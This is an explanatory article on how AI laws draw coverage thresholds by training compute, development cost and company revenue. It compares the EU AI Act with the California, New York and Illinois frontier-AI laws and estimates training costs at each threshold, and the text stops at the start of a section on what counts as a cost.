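# Thresholds in AI regulation: compute, development cost and company size, and whom each covers

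## What a threshold does and how AI laws draw one

A threshold in AI regulation is a numerical test that determines which developers, or which of their models, a law covers. The most common test measures training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on advanced AI that use this kind of test. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold takes on duties such as publishing safety documents or reporting serious incidents. Legislators and researchers have also used or proposed tests based on the money spent on a model, the size of the company that developed it, the number of people who use it, and its performance in evaluations for dangerous abilities.

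A law on advanced AI can hardly work without a threshold. Otherwise, a student who trains a small language model on a single rented chip might have to file a plan for preventing catastrophes, which nobody proposes. A legislature also cannot just regulate "dangerous" developers and let each company decide whether it is one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, warns that this approach invites widespread non-compliance, and points to an earlier New York rule on AI that left companies to judge for themselves whether they were covered.

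A threshold is a rule that compares some quantity with a set value and gives those above the value more scrutiny than those below it. American law has many such rules. Businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue are exempt from certain record-keeping duties under the Fair Labor Standards Act. Banks with $250 billion or more in assets face heightened scrutiny from the Federal Reserve. The labour rule exempts firms too small to manage the paperwork, while the banking rule identifies firms whose failure would harm the wider economy. A single AI threshold often has to serve both purposes.

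A threshold is over-inclusive if it covers developers whom lawmakers did not mean to reach. It is under-inclusive if it misses developers they did mean to reach, which leaves risky systems outside the rules written for them. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a think-tank commentary from August 2026, calls over-inclusion a "compliance tax" because developers whose models threaten no catastrophe must still pay for risk frameworks, audits and reports. The neutral term is compliance cost, meaning the money and staff time a covered developer spends to meet its legal duties.

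Some error is unavoidable because, as Bommasani and colleagues note, most risks increase gradually while a threshold is a single cutoff. They also note that the quantity a threshold uses is only a proxy for risk, chosen partly because it can be measured. Raising the threshold reduces over-inclusion but increases under-inclusion, and lowering it does the reverse. Only a better-chosen quantity can reduce both, so the debate over AI thresholds is at least as much about what to measure as about where to set the number.

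### Operations, and how many of them

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single calculation by a computer, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare that total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed is measured in operations per second. The laws' compute thresholds apply only to the total, which can be the same for a slow cluster of chips that runs for months and a fast one that runs for days.

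The totals are so large that people usually write them as powers of ten. The number 10^23 is a 1 followed by 23 zeros, and each increase of one in the exponent multiplies the amount by ten. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 10^23 FLOP as the typical amount of compute used to train a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on a large dataset. Such a model is small by present standards. A developer with 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second (roughly the peak rate of Nvidia's H100 chip), could perform 10^23 operations in 17 minutes, 10^25 in 28 hours, 10^26 in 12 days and 10^27 in about four months. A single chip would need three years for 10^23 and about 32,000 years for 10^27. Real training runs take longer because they achieve only part of the peak rate.

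*What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that at least 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, and that only a handful had passed 10^26. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first to pass 10^26, according to the Center for Data Innovation.

A compute threshold also depends on which training counts toward the total. California's SB 53, reproduced from the official text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, which developers call post-training. If post-training did not count, a company could stop its first run just below the threshold and do the rest of the training afterward.

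In ordinary use, a "frontier model" is one of the most capable models of its time; Sexton listed seven in May 2026. In the American state laws, it is a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 operations. As better models appear, a model soon stops being a frontier model in the ordinary sense, but it remains one under these laws unless the legislature changes the threshold.

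### Four families of measure

Bommasani and colleagues sort the things a law could count into four families, each with a precedent outside AI.

- **Developer-level** measures describe the company, for instance by its head count or revenue. US workplace-safety rules partly exempt businesses with at most ten employees from keeping injury logs.
- **Cost-level** measures describe the resources that went into a model. The parallel here is looser: the US Clean Air Act requires permits of plants that emit more than a set tonnage of pollutants.
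- **Model-level** measures describe the finished product, such as its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities. US law limits lead in children's products in the same spirit, by laboratory test.
- **Impact-level** measures describe what happens after release, such as how many businesses depend on a model. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

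Training compute belongs to the cost-level family. The report acknowledges that policymakers have used it as a proxy for capability, misuse risk and later harm. But it measures the computation used to train a model, and evidence about a particular model's capabilities or risks can differ from what that amount suggests. Dollars spent on a model belong to the same family, although a compute threshold and a development-cost threshold diverge as computing gets cheaper.

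The families also differ in when the quantity is known. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but test results exist only once there is a model to test, and user numbers only after release. This limits what a law can require. Rules on handling training data, for example, make little sense if the developer learns that it is in scope only after the model has gone on sale. Bommasani and colleagues add two more considerations, how hard the quantity is to measure and whether an outsider can check it. California's SB 53 lists all three as matters for the state's Department of Technology to weigh when it recommends changes to the law's definitions.

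### How the present lines arose

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, contained what Pistillo and colleagues call the first living example of a compute threshold. It set reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a level no model on the market had then reached. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but legislators elsewhere had already taken up the idea, and those in California had also taken up the 10^26 figure.

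The EU set its threshold ten times lower. Its AI Act, which the European Parliament and Council adopted in June 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A developer may rebut this presumption by showing that its model is weaker than the most advanced ones. The European Commission may also designate other models, using criteria beyond compute (European Commission, 2025).

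California Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, with the 10^26 threshold, in February 2024. The version that reached Governor Newsom also required that the compute cost more than $100 million, and he vetoed it that September. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped the cost condition. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators narrowed SB 53 by removing models below the compute threshold. They also replaced the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered with a yearly report of recommendations to the legislature. Changing California's threshold therefore requires a new statute, while the European Commission can amend the EU's.

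Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, after amendments replaced its original tests with California's language, and Illinois followed with SB 315 on 7 July. The law firm alert *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard, since developers of the most advanced models will operate in all three states. Congress had passed no comprehensive framework by September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), though a bipartisan House draft uses the same 10^26 threshold.

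As of December 2026, only the European and Californian thresholds are in force. The EU's duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them against providers of the most advanced models since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, 2026). New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Polk, 2026). Illinois's law takes effect the same day, but its outside audit requirement, which neither of the other states has, does not apply until 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

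| Law | Compute line | Status, December 2026 | What crossing the line triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 (a guideline, not an absolute rule) | In force | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | 10^25 (a presumption) | In force | The duties above, plus notice to the Commission, model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
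| California SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Transparency report for each new model, incident reports; for large developers, also a published safety framework and risk assessments |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Disclosures, published risk documents, incident reports, with the heaviest duties on large developers |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Disclosure to the state, whistleblower protections; for large developers from 2028, a safety framework and a yearly outside audit |

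"Large" in the three American laws refers to a company's revenue, so a company that meets only the compute threshold has the lighter set of duties. In the EU, meeting the compute threshold is enough to bring the full set.

### Two aims behind one number

People who defend thresholds usually want to identify the models that could do great harm and to place duties only on those who can bear them. They often conflate these two aims. Pistillo and colleagues argue that training compute serves both. They say it tracks a model's performance and therefore, roughly, its risk, and that a high threshold exempts small companies, universities and individual researchers because cutting-edge training costs millions of dollars. Either claim could be false even if the other is true.

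SB 53 sometimes blends the aim of covering the most advanced AI with the aim of sparing small companies, and sometimes separates them. In one finding, the legislature wanted warning of risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", which treats smaller companies as if they were always behind it. In another, it acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that California may then need further legislation. The instructions for updating the law keep the aims separate, since the definition of "frontier model" is to follow the frontier of AI development and the definition of "large frontier developer" is to pick out developers who are "well-resourced".

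A ten-person firm might make a dangerous model cheaply by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a stronger one, while a rich retailer might train an enormous but harmless shopping assistant. A rule meant to target dangerous models would cover only the firm, while a rule based only on who can afford the paperwork would cover only the retailer. Whether covering either company counts as "over-inclusion" therefore depends on which aim the rule is meant to serve.

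A single number can serve both aims only if the developers of dangerous models are also the wealthy ones. In 2023 that was a reasonable assumption for a threshold of 10^26 operations, since only a very rich developer could have reached it and the result would probably have been among the most capable models in existence. Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers not to rely on this assumption and to choose a measure that fits the purpose: revenue or head count to protect startups, test results to detect dangerous abilities, and reach to detect wide disruption. They would use training compute, if at all, as an easy first filter for deciding which developers deserve a closer look. That is sensible, but a developer that the filter misses never gets the closer look.

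Supporters and critics of compute thresholds disagree on three questions. The first is whether a fixed threshold will keep exempting small developers as computing gets cheaper. A growing number of models above the threshold would not prove that small developers are now covered, since a few rich companies may have trained most of those models. The second is what each kind of threshold misses. A compute threshold can miss a model distilled with little compute, a revenue threshold can miss a well-funded laboratory with nothing yet to sell, a user threshold can miss a model that its developer keeps in-house, and a capability threshold can miss whatever the evaluators did not think to test. The third is how burdensome coverage is. In California, a smaller developer's routine duty is to publish about a page on each new model, with items such as its release date, languages and intended uses. If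 coverage requires only that, covering a few developers too many does little harm, but the same mistake would be much more expensive if coverage required a yearly outside audit.

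## The case for counting training compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the fullest argument for a compute threshold. Heim and Koessler wrote it at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford, when the two main examples of such thresholds were in President Biden's executive order and the EU's AI Act. A regulator has to pick out a few possibly dangerous models from a great many harmless ones, early and with little effort. Heim and Koessler think training compute is currently the best quantity for this, even though some others are more closely related to the risks that worry the regulator.

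Much of the appeal of training compute is that a developer can calculate it, either from the model's design and the amount of training data or from records of which chips ran and for how long. There is no standard method, as Heim and Koessler admit, but they think the details matter little while the compute in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. A disagreement of 10 or 20 percent over the total would affect only a developer very close to the threshold.

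They would count only the first large training run, not post-training. In 2024 fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to total training compute, and 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. California and the EU count later training as well. Developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, so counting later training now looks like the better choice.

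Developers know a model's training compute early because a large run occupies tens of thousands of chips, so a company works out how long the run will last and what it will cost before committing to it. Heim and Koessler see a security benefit in this, since a developer who expects to pass the threshold can guard the model against theft during the run.

Outsiders can also check the figure. A cloud company records how many chip-hours it sells to a customer, and can confirm the number to a regulator without seeing the customer's data or code. The regulator would need more access, and perhaps staff able to rerun the tests, to check a claim about what a model can do. The compute figure is harder to check when a developer trains in its own data centre, because no other company has the records.

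Heim and Koessler also consider compute hard to game. A developer can train a model to do badly on a benchmark and lose little else, but to lower its compute figure it has to train less, which produces a weaker model if its methods stay the same. Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of expert workshops for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, were less confident. They expected strict duties to encourage creative accounting, and compared this to the US rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led many people to split large payments into smaller ones. Both views can be right, because performing fewer operations weakens a model but leaving some out of the total does not. How hard compute is to game therefore depends heavily on the counting rules.

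The connection between compute and risk is looser and runs through three correlations. More compute tends to reduce a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. Lower loss tends to go with greater abilities. Greater abilities tend to go with greater risk, because people can misuse the model for more things and will rely on it more heavily. Each correlation is imperfect, and together they make the link between compute and risk weaker still. If each were 0.8 (an illustrative number), and compute affected risk only through these steps, compute and risk would correlate at about 0.5. Heim and Koessler themselves call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

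### A filter before the real test

Because the proxy is crude, Heim and Koessler give the threshold a limited role. Passing it should oblige a developer to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks. The choice of safeguards should then depend on the results. Some precautions can begin as soon as a model passes the threshold, but the developer should be free to drop them if they prove unnecessary.

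Heim and Koessler's general rule is that a crude measure should trigger duties that are cheap and easy to reverse, and that stricter duties call for a higher threshold. The US Environmental Protection Agency assesses ecological risk in a similar way. It first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and carries out a fuller study only if it does. Heim and Koessler would leave compute out of most AI law, because bias in hiring software and copyright infringement can come from a model of any size.

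Pistillo and colleagues reach much the same position, though not independently, since Heim is one of them. They describe the threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and want a mechanism for updating it. They add that compute is essential to training, so no developer can train a model without using what the regulator counts.

Toner and Fist provide more independent support. Their workshops included both sceptics and supporters of regulation, though staff from Microsoft and OpenAI served as technical contributors, and Toner was on the board of OpenAI's non-profit at the time. They noted that the most compute-intensive models of the time cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Regulation aimed at that bracket "would automatically exempt smaller developers", which they found appealing for competition. But they doubted that compute could be the only criterion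 in the long term, since new methods might use it differently or need less of it. Possible remedies were a narrow threshold with extra criteria that bring in further models, or a broad threshold with a way for companies to exempt themselves. The EU combines the two through its rebuttable presumption and its power to designate further models.

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a commentary from the AI news site Transformer, accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy but argues that judging each model by its dangerous abilities would be more burdensome, because those abilities would first have to be identified. Without a filter, every startup would have to run expensive tests on every new model, nearly all of them pointless. This is a good argument against replacing thresholds with capability tests, but a weaker one against filtering by another easily measured quantity, such as company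 revenue. Transformer's claim that only a handful of the largest companies would have to comply also assumes "a compute threshold that slowly rises over time", unlike California's fixed one.

These arguments all depend on the premise that a developer who performs enough operations must have a lot of money. For that to be true, the number of operations must imply a large bill for the final training run, that bill must imply a large total cost of development, and the total cost must imply a developer with ample resources.

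### From operations to the bill for the final run

The number of operations in a training run follows from the size of the model and the amount of text. A language model learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. To work out how each parameter should change, it performs about four more. This gives a standard approximation:

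training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 16.7 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10^25 operations. A model with 1 billion parameters needs 10^23 for the same text, in line with the European Commission's figure for a model of that size. If a model activates only a fraction of its parameters for each token, only those parameters count. The formula describes the first large training run. Reinforcement learning adds a different kind of operation, because the model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them.

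Two more steps turn operations into money:

chip-hours = training compute ÷ (effective operations per second × 3,600)

cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

A chip's effective speed is below its peak because it spends part of its time waiting for data. Suppose a chip achieves 4 × 10^14 operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. It performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so 10^25 operations take about 6.9 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million, and the cost rises in proportion to the compute.

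The best source for 2026 inputs is *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), a study for Epoch AI that uses the same formula. Denain and Wu assume Nvidia's H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100 (9.89 × 10^14 operations per second) but slower memory and slower connections between chips. They put utilisation, the share of peak speed a chip achieves in practice, at 15 to 35 percent for the main training run, and the rental price at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

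| Training compute | Chip-hours at 4 × 10^14 per second | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost with Denain and Wu's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 69,000 | $140,000 | $120,000 to $560,000 |
| 10^25 | 6.9 million | $14 million | $12 million to $56 million |
| 10^26 | 69 million | $140 million | $120 million to $560 million |
| 10^27 | 690 million | $1.4 billion | $1.2 billion to $5.6 billion |

The low end of each range in the last column assumes the highest utilisation and the lowest price, and the high end assumes the lowest utilisation and the highest price, so most actual costs should fall well inside the range. The geometric mean of the two ends is about $26 million for 10^25 operations and $260 million for 10^26.

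Heim and Koessler's own figures are lower, at $7 million and $70 million. They assumed an H100 costs $1.80 an hour, which they called rather optimistic. Their assumption about speed seems even more optimistic. Their figures imply that each chip performs about 7 × 10^14 operations per second, or 72 percent of its peak, which is twice the top of Denain and Wu's range. More realistic inputs raise the cost, so Heim and Koessler understated their case on this point.

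The price of an operation also differs between developers at the same date. Chips run faster when they calculate with less precise numbers, so a developer who switches to an 8-bit format pays about a third less for the same compute, by Denain and Wu's figures. Reinforcement learning raises the price, because generating text leaves much of a chip's capacity idle. An operation costs two and a half times as much at 10 percent utilisation as at 25 percent. A developer using chips newer than the H800 will pay less if the chips' speed has risen by more than their rental price. These differences can make one developer's bill several times another's, but they seldom make up for a tenfold gap in compute, which is the gap between the European and American thresholds.

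Cost estimates for actual models are about as large as expected. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of the models it released, including GPT-4.5. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database, with data to July 2026, to chart the cost of the most expensive training run to date. That cost has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars. The estimates spread the purchase price of the chips over the run and add energy, rather than using rental prices, but they are still in the same range as the row for 10^26.

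Training with many operations means a large bill, with one exception. A small firm that fine-tunes someone else's large model pays only for the fine-tuning, but it can still exceed the threshold if a law adds the original training operations to the firm's own.

### From the final run to the cost of development

Before the final training run, a developer runs smaller-scale experiments, generates artificial training data, and trains models it never releases. Denain and Wu compared what OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai spent on computing for all their research and development with what the final runs of their released models probably cost. The OpenAI figures are earlier Epoch AI estimates. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese companies, had to disclose their research computing costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

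| Company and period | Research computing | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

Experiments take most of the money because a failed large run is so expensive. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, described the experiments as a way to make sure the algorithm is right before the company bets on it.

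The shares are rough. MiniMax's video generator Hailuo 02 accounts for about 40 percent of the company's estimated training compute, and its cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12 percent, which Denain and Wu regard as a lower bound. Z.ai's total covers only the computing it bought from other companies, so its true share may be smaller than 12.3 percent. The percentages are also shares of spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

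Even so, the final run was a minority of the cost at three very different companies, though its share varied widely. OpenAI spent about ten dollars on research computing for each dollar it spent on final runs, while MiniMax spent between four and five. Denain and Wu suggest this may be because a company behind the leaders can learn from them what works and skip some of the experiments. They leave the question open because MiniMax fits that explanation but Z.ai does not.

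A model can use less training compute than another from the same company and still cost more to develop. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop once experiments are included. OpenAI's spending on research computing was also rising, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. A training compute threshold set between the two models would have covered GPT-4.5, which was probably cheaper to develop, and missed GPT-5.

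Staff costs are additional. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the pay of a junior research scientist at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Fifty such scientists would cost an American laboratory $17.5 million a year, which is two-thirds of the mid-range compute cost of a run of 10^25 operations and less than 1 percent of the cost of a run of 10^27. Compute is thus a poorer guide to total cost for smaller models, where wages make up more of the total and differ more from place to place.

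Anthropic's projected spending for 2025 gives some idea of the proportions at a leading company. Epoch AI derived total expenses of $9.7 billion from press reports of the projections. About $4.1 billion of that was for computing for research and training, $2.7 billion was for running models for customers, and the remaining $2.9 billion was for staff and everything else, including any data the company bought.

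These sums have since grown. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Less than a third of that went to serving customers, and more than half went to research and development. Anthropic therefore spent more on compute for research and development in those six months than in all of 2025. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

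At that rate, Anthropic spends as much as a mid-range 10^26 run costs in about two and a half days. The threshold was meant to identify extraordinary effort, but a run that reaches it now takes up only a small part of a leading developer's budget.

None of this weakens the claim that a high threshold spares small developers, because any developer that passes the threshold must at least pay for the final training run. If typical developers spend four or ten times as much in total, the real barrier is higher than the cost of that run suggests. A latecomer who copies the leaders' methods might get by with few experiments, but it would still have to pay for the run. The variation does make it harder for regulators to estimate a developer's total spending from its compute. They would need to know that developer's ratio of total spending to the cost of the final run, which can differ by a factor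 of two or more even among three companies.

### From the cost of development to the developer's resources

A company that paid $260 million for a training run had at least that much to spend, so a large training run usually indicates a developer with money. But someone else may have supplied the computing. A university group can train on a public supercomputer for free, and a startup can receive computing credits from a cloud company that invests in it. Neither could have used that computing time or those credits to hire lawyers and safety staff.

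A model's development cost also doesn't show how much money the developer has left. A startup that has put most of its investors' money into one model may have thirty employees, no sales and little cash. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and took in $16.8 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Both companies would cross the same cost threshold if they developed the same model.

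For sparing small developers, though, the useful comparison is between the cost of training and the cost of complying with the law. If compliance costs $1 million, it adds less than half a percent to the cost of a $260 million run, and a company that could raise $260 million could almost certainly have raised another $1 million. For a run of 10^23 operations, which costs about $260,000, compliance would cost nearly four times as much as the training.

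Passing a high threshold is good evidence that a company has money, but staying below it doesn't show that a company is poor. A rich company may train small models because they are cheaper to run, or may get strong results from little compute.

### How much of the claim holds in late 2026

The claim that a compute threshold spares small actors is almost entirely true at 10^26 operations, the American threshold. A training run of that size would cost $120 million even with the most favourable of Denain and Wu's inputs. MiniMax's entire research computing budget for the year in their study was $141 million, so the run would have used most of that budget at the lowest price and cost nearly twice the budget at the mid-range price. MiniMax is much smaller than OpenAI, but it is not a small business by any ordinary definition. If a company of its size could barely have paid for such a run, then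 academics, individual researchers and ordinary startups are safe from the threshold. The exceptions are a developer that uses computing provided by someone else and a firm that fine-tunes an existing model and has that model's training operations counted as its own.

At 10^25 operations, the European threshold for systemic risk, the claim is true of a narrower group. Training a model of that size costs $12 million to $56 million, which is more than most university laboratories and young companies can afford. MiniMax could have afforded it. Its final runs for the year cost about $32 million in total, which at the mid-range price would have bought slightly more than 10^25 operations if the company had put all of it into one model. The cost of compute therefore doesn't keep a company like MiniMax below the threshold, and whether the EU should want to exempt such a company is a political question.

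Training a model with 10^23 FLOP costs a few hundred thousand dollars, the size of an ordinary research grant or a startup's first round of funding, so a threshold at that level does not show that a developer is wealthy. The EU attaches only its lighter duties to models of this size, which fits Heim and Koessler's rule that stricter duties call for a higher threshold. Those lighter duties still need a justification other than the developers' wealth.

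## The case for counting dollars spent on a model

A compute threshold exempts small developers only while computing stays expensive. A development-cost threshold covers a model once its developer has spent more than a stated sum on making it, so it doesn't depend on the price of an operation. It is also easier to understand, because few people know what 10^26 operations cost, but anyone can see that a university laboratory will not spend $100 million on a training run.

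Senator Wiener added a $100 million condition to California's SB 1047 in mid-2024. "We're not looking to cover startups," he said, according to Transformer's *Wiener*. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a commentary on the change, argued that a company that spends over $100 million on compute can hardly claim to be the little guy. It conceded that developers would now need to know the market price of compute to know exactly where the threshold lay.

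A dollar figure also keeps a fixed compute threshold from covering cheaper models as the price of compute falls. A run of just over 10^26 operations costs about $260 million at the mid-range 2026 price. If, for illustration, the price of an operation halved every two years, the same run would cost about $130 million in 2028.

| | End of 2026 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the run | $260 million | $65 million |
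| Operations that $100 million buys | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| Does a rule of "over 10^26" cover it? | Yes | Yes |
| Does a rule of "over 10^26 and over $100 million" cover it? | Yes | No |

When a law requires both conditions, the real threshold is the higher of 10^26 operations and the number of operations that $100 million buys. On these assumptions, the compute figure would determine which models the law covers until the autumn of 2029, and the dollar figure would after that. By the end of 2036, a developer could use 1.2 × 10^27 operations before the law applied.

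A cost threshold may miss dangerous models that are cheap to train. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee acknowledged this in June 2024, in an analysis that otherwise supported the bill. If training runs of 10^26 operations came to cost less than $100 million and the resulting models proved capable of causing catastrophes, the legislature might have to change the dollar figure.

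### California's SB 1047

The bill, as reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models trained with "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" if that computing cost more than $100 million. The developer had to calculate the cost from "the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training". Because a model had to meet both conditions, the dollar threshold could only narrow the bill's coverage.

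From 2027 a state agency could have replaced the 10^26 figure by regulation, but it could not have changed the $100 million figure, which would have risen only with consumer prices. It could therefore have raised the overall threshold freely but lowered it only to a limited extent. At the mid-range 2026 price, lowering the compute figure below 3.8 × 10^25 would have covered no more models, because smaller training runs cost less than $100 million.

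A lower threshold applied to companies that fine-tuned a covered model. They became responsible for the result if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. In a letter to Wiener dated 2 August 2024, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2024) complained that the bill covered fine-tuning regardless of cost. Amendments of 15 August added the $10 million figure, which the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* describes as permanent and beyond any agency's power to change. The figure protected small firms in case the agency later lowered the compute threshold. At 2026 prices, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $78 million, so without such a change the dollar figure would have mattered only if prices fell to about an eighth of that level.

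The committee had found a different weakness in the fine-tuning rule, which would have left the original developer responsible for a model's safety even after a small firm had changed the model's behaviour for almost nothing. OpenAI had reported that its models' behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 samples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. By comparison, GPT-4 was trained on about 13 trillion tokens, according to leaked figures that the committee thought were in the right range.

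In its letter, a16z also called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless" because, it said, even early-stage startups routinely spent more than that on training. As evidence, it cited the many startups, including several it had funded, that had raised well over $100 million. But a startup that raises $100 million need not spend it all on one model. MiniMax, for example, spent about $32 million in total on its final training runs for a whole year. In a footnote, a16z makes the better point that even well-funded startups spend most of their money on compute and have little left for lawyers.

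### Newsom's objection to measuring size

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to both halves of the test. He thought that regulating only the most expensive and largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored how people use a model, including whether it makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data, yet applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one.

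These objections to cost and compute as measures of danger do not address the claim that a $100 million condition spares small developers. Newsom's example of a dangerous small model is an argument for covering more developers. Judging systems by their "actual risks", as he preferred, would also bring back the expense of testing every model.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 figure. The main difference was in the duties. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, to hire an outside auditor every year, and to withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 mainly requires them to publish and report information. Newsom was evidently willing to accept a crude measure when it triggered lighter duties, much as Heim and Koessler recommend.

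### New York's first version

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, relied on dollars more heavily. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defines compute cost as the price of the "compute used in the final training run of a model", at average published prices for cloud computing in the United States when training starts. A model counted as a frontier model in either of two cases:

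- its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost above $100 million; or
- its developer made it by "applying knowledge distillation" to a model of the first kind, at a compute cost above $5 million.

At the mid-range 2026 price, $5 million buys about 2 × 10^24 operations, a fiftieth of the main compute threshold. This was the only provision in either bill where a dollar threshold covered models that the compute threshold did not.

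The $5 million test for distilled models brought in few small companies, however, because the duties fell only on a "large developer", which had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total on training such models. A startup that distilled models for $6 million each would have had no duties until it had made 17 of them. The bill set no time limit on the total, so a company that kept distilling models could have become a large developer after several years. Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, points out in a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?* that this gap is common in training-cost thresholds. A model distilled from another distilled model escaped the $5 million test.

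The commentary *RTFB the RAISE Act* called the bill's definition of compute cost "as clear and generous as one could hope" and expected the $100 million condition to be the main limit on which models the bill covered. At 2026 prices the compute threshold would have been the tighter limit, since a run of 10^26 operations costs at least $120 million on Denain and Wu's inputs. The dollar condition would have begun to exclude more models once prices fell enough to bring the cost of such a run below $100 million.

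Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature rewrite it. She had opened negotiations by proposing text almost identical to California's SB 53, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). In her approval message, quoted in Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025), she criticised "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) treats the alignment with California as the answer to that criticism. Hochul herself spoke of "a unified benchmark" among the leading technology states, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

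New York seems to have dropped its cost test because California didn't have one, which isn't an argument against counting dollars. The bill's sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, had wanted to use computing cost to decide which companies the law covered. Many AI developers raise millions or billions of dollars from investors while earning little or nothing, and Chinese developers generally have lower revenue, so a spending test would cover companies that a revenue test misses.

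The March 2026 amendments removed the $100 million condition and the rule on distilled models, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. They also replaced the $100 million spending total with a test of annual revenue above $500 million. Without the cost condition, models above 10^26 operations will fall under the law even when falling prices make them cheap to train, though a developer without much revenue will have only the lighter duties. But a company that spends a billion dollars on training and sells nothing now escapes the heavier duties that the original bill would have imposed.

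### What counts as a cost

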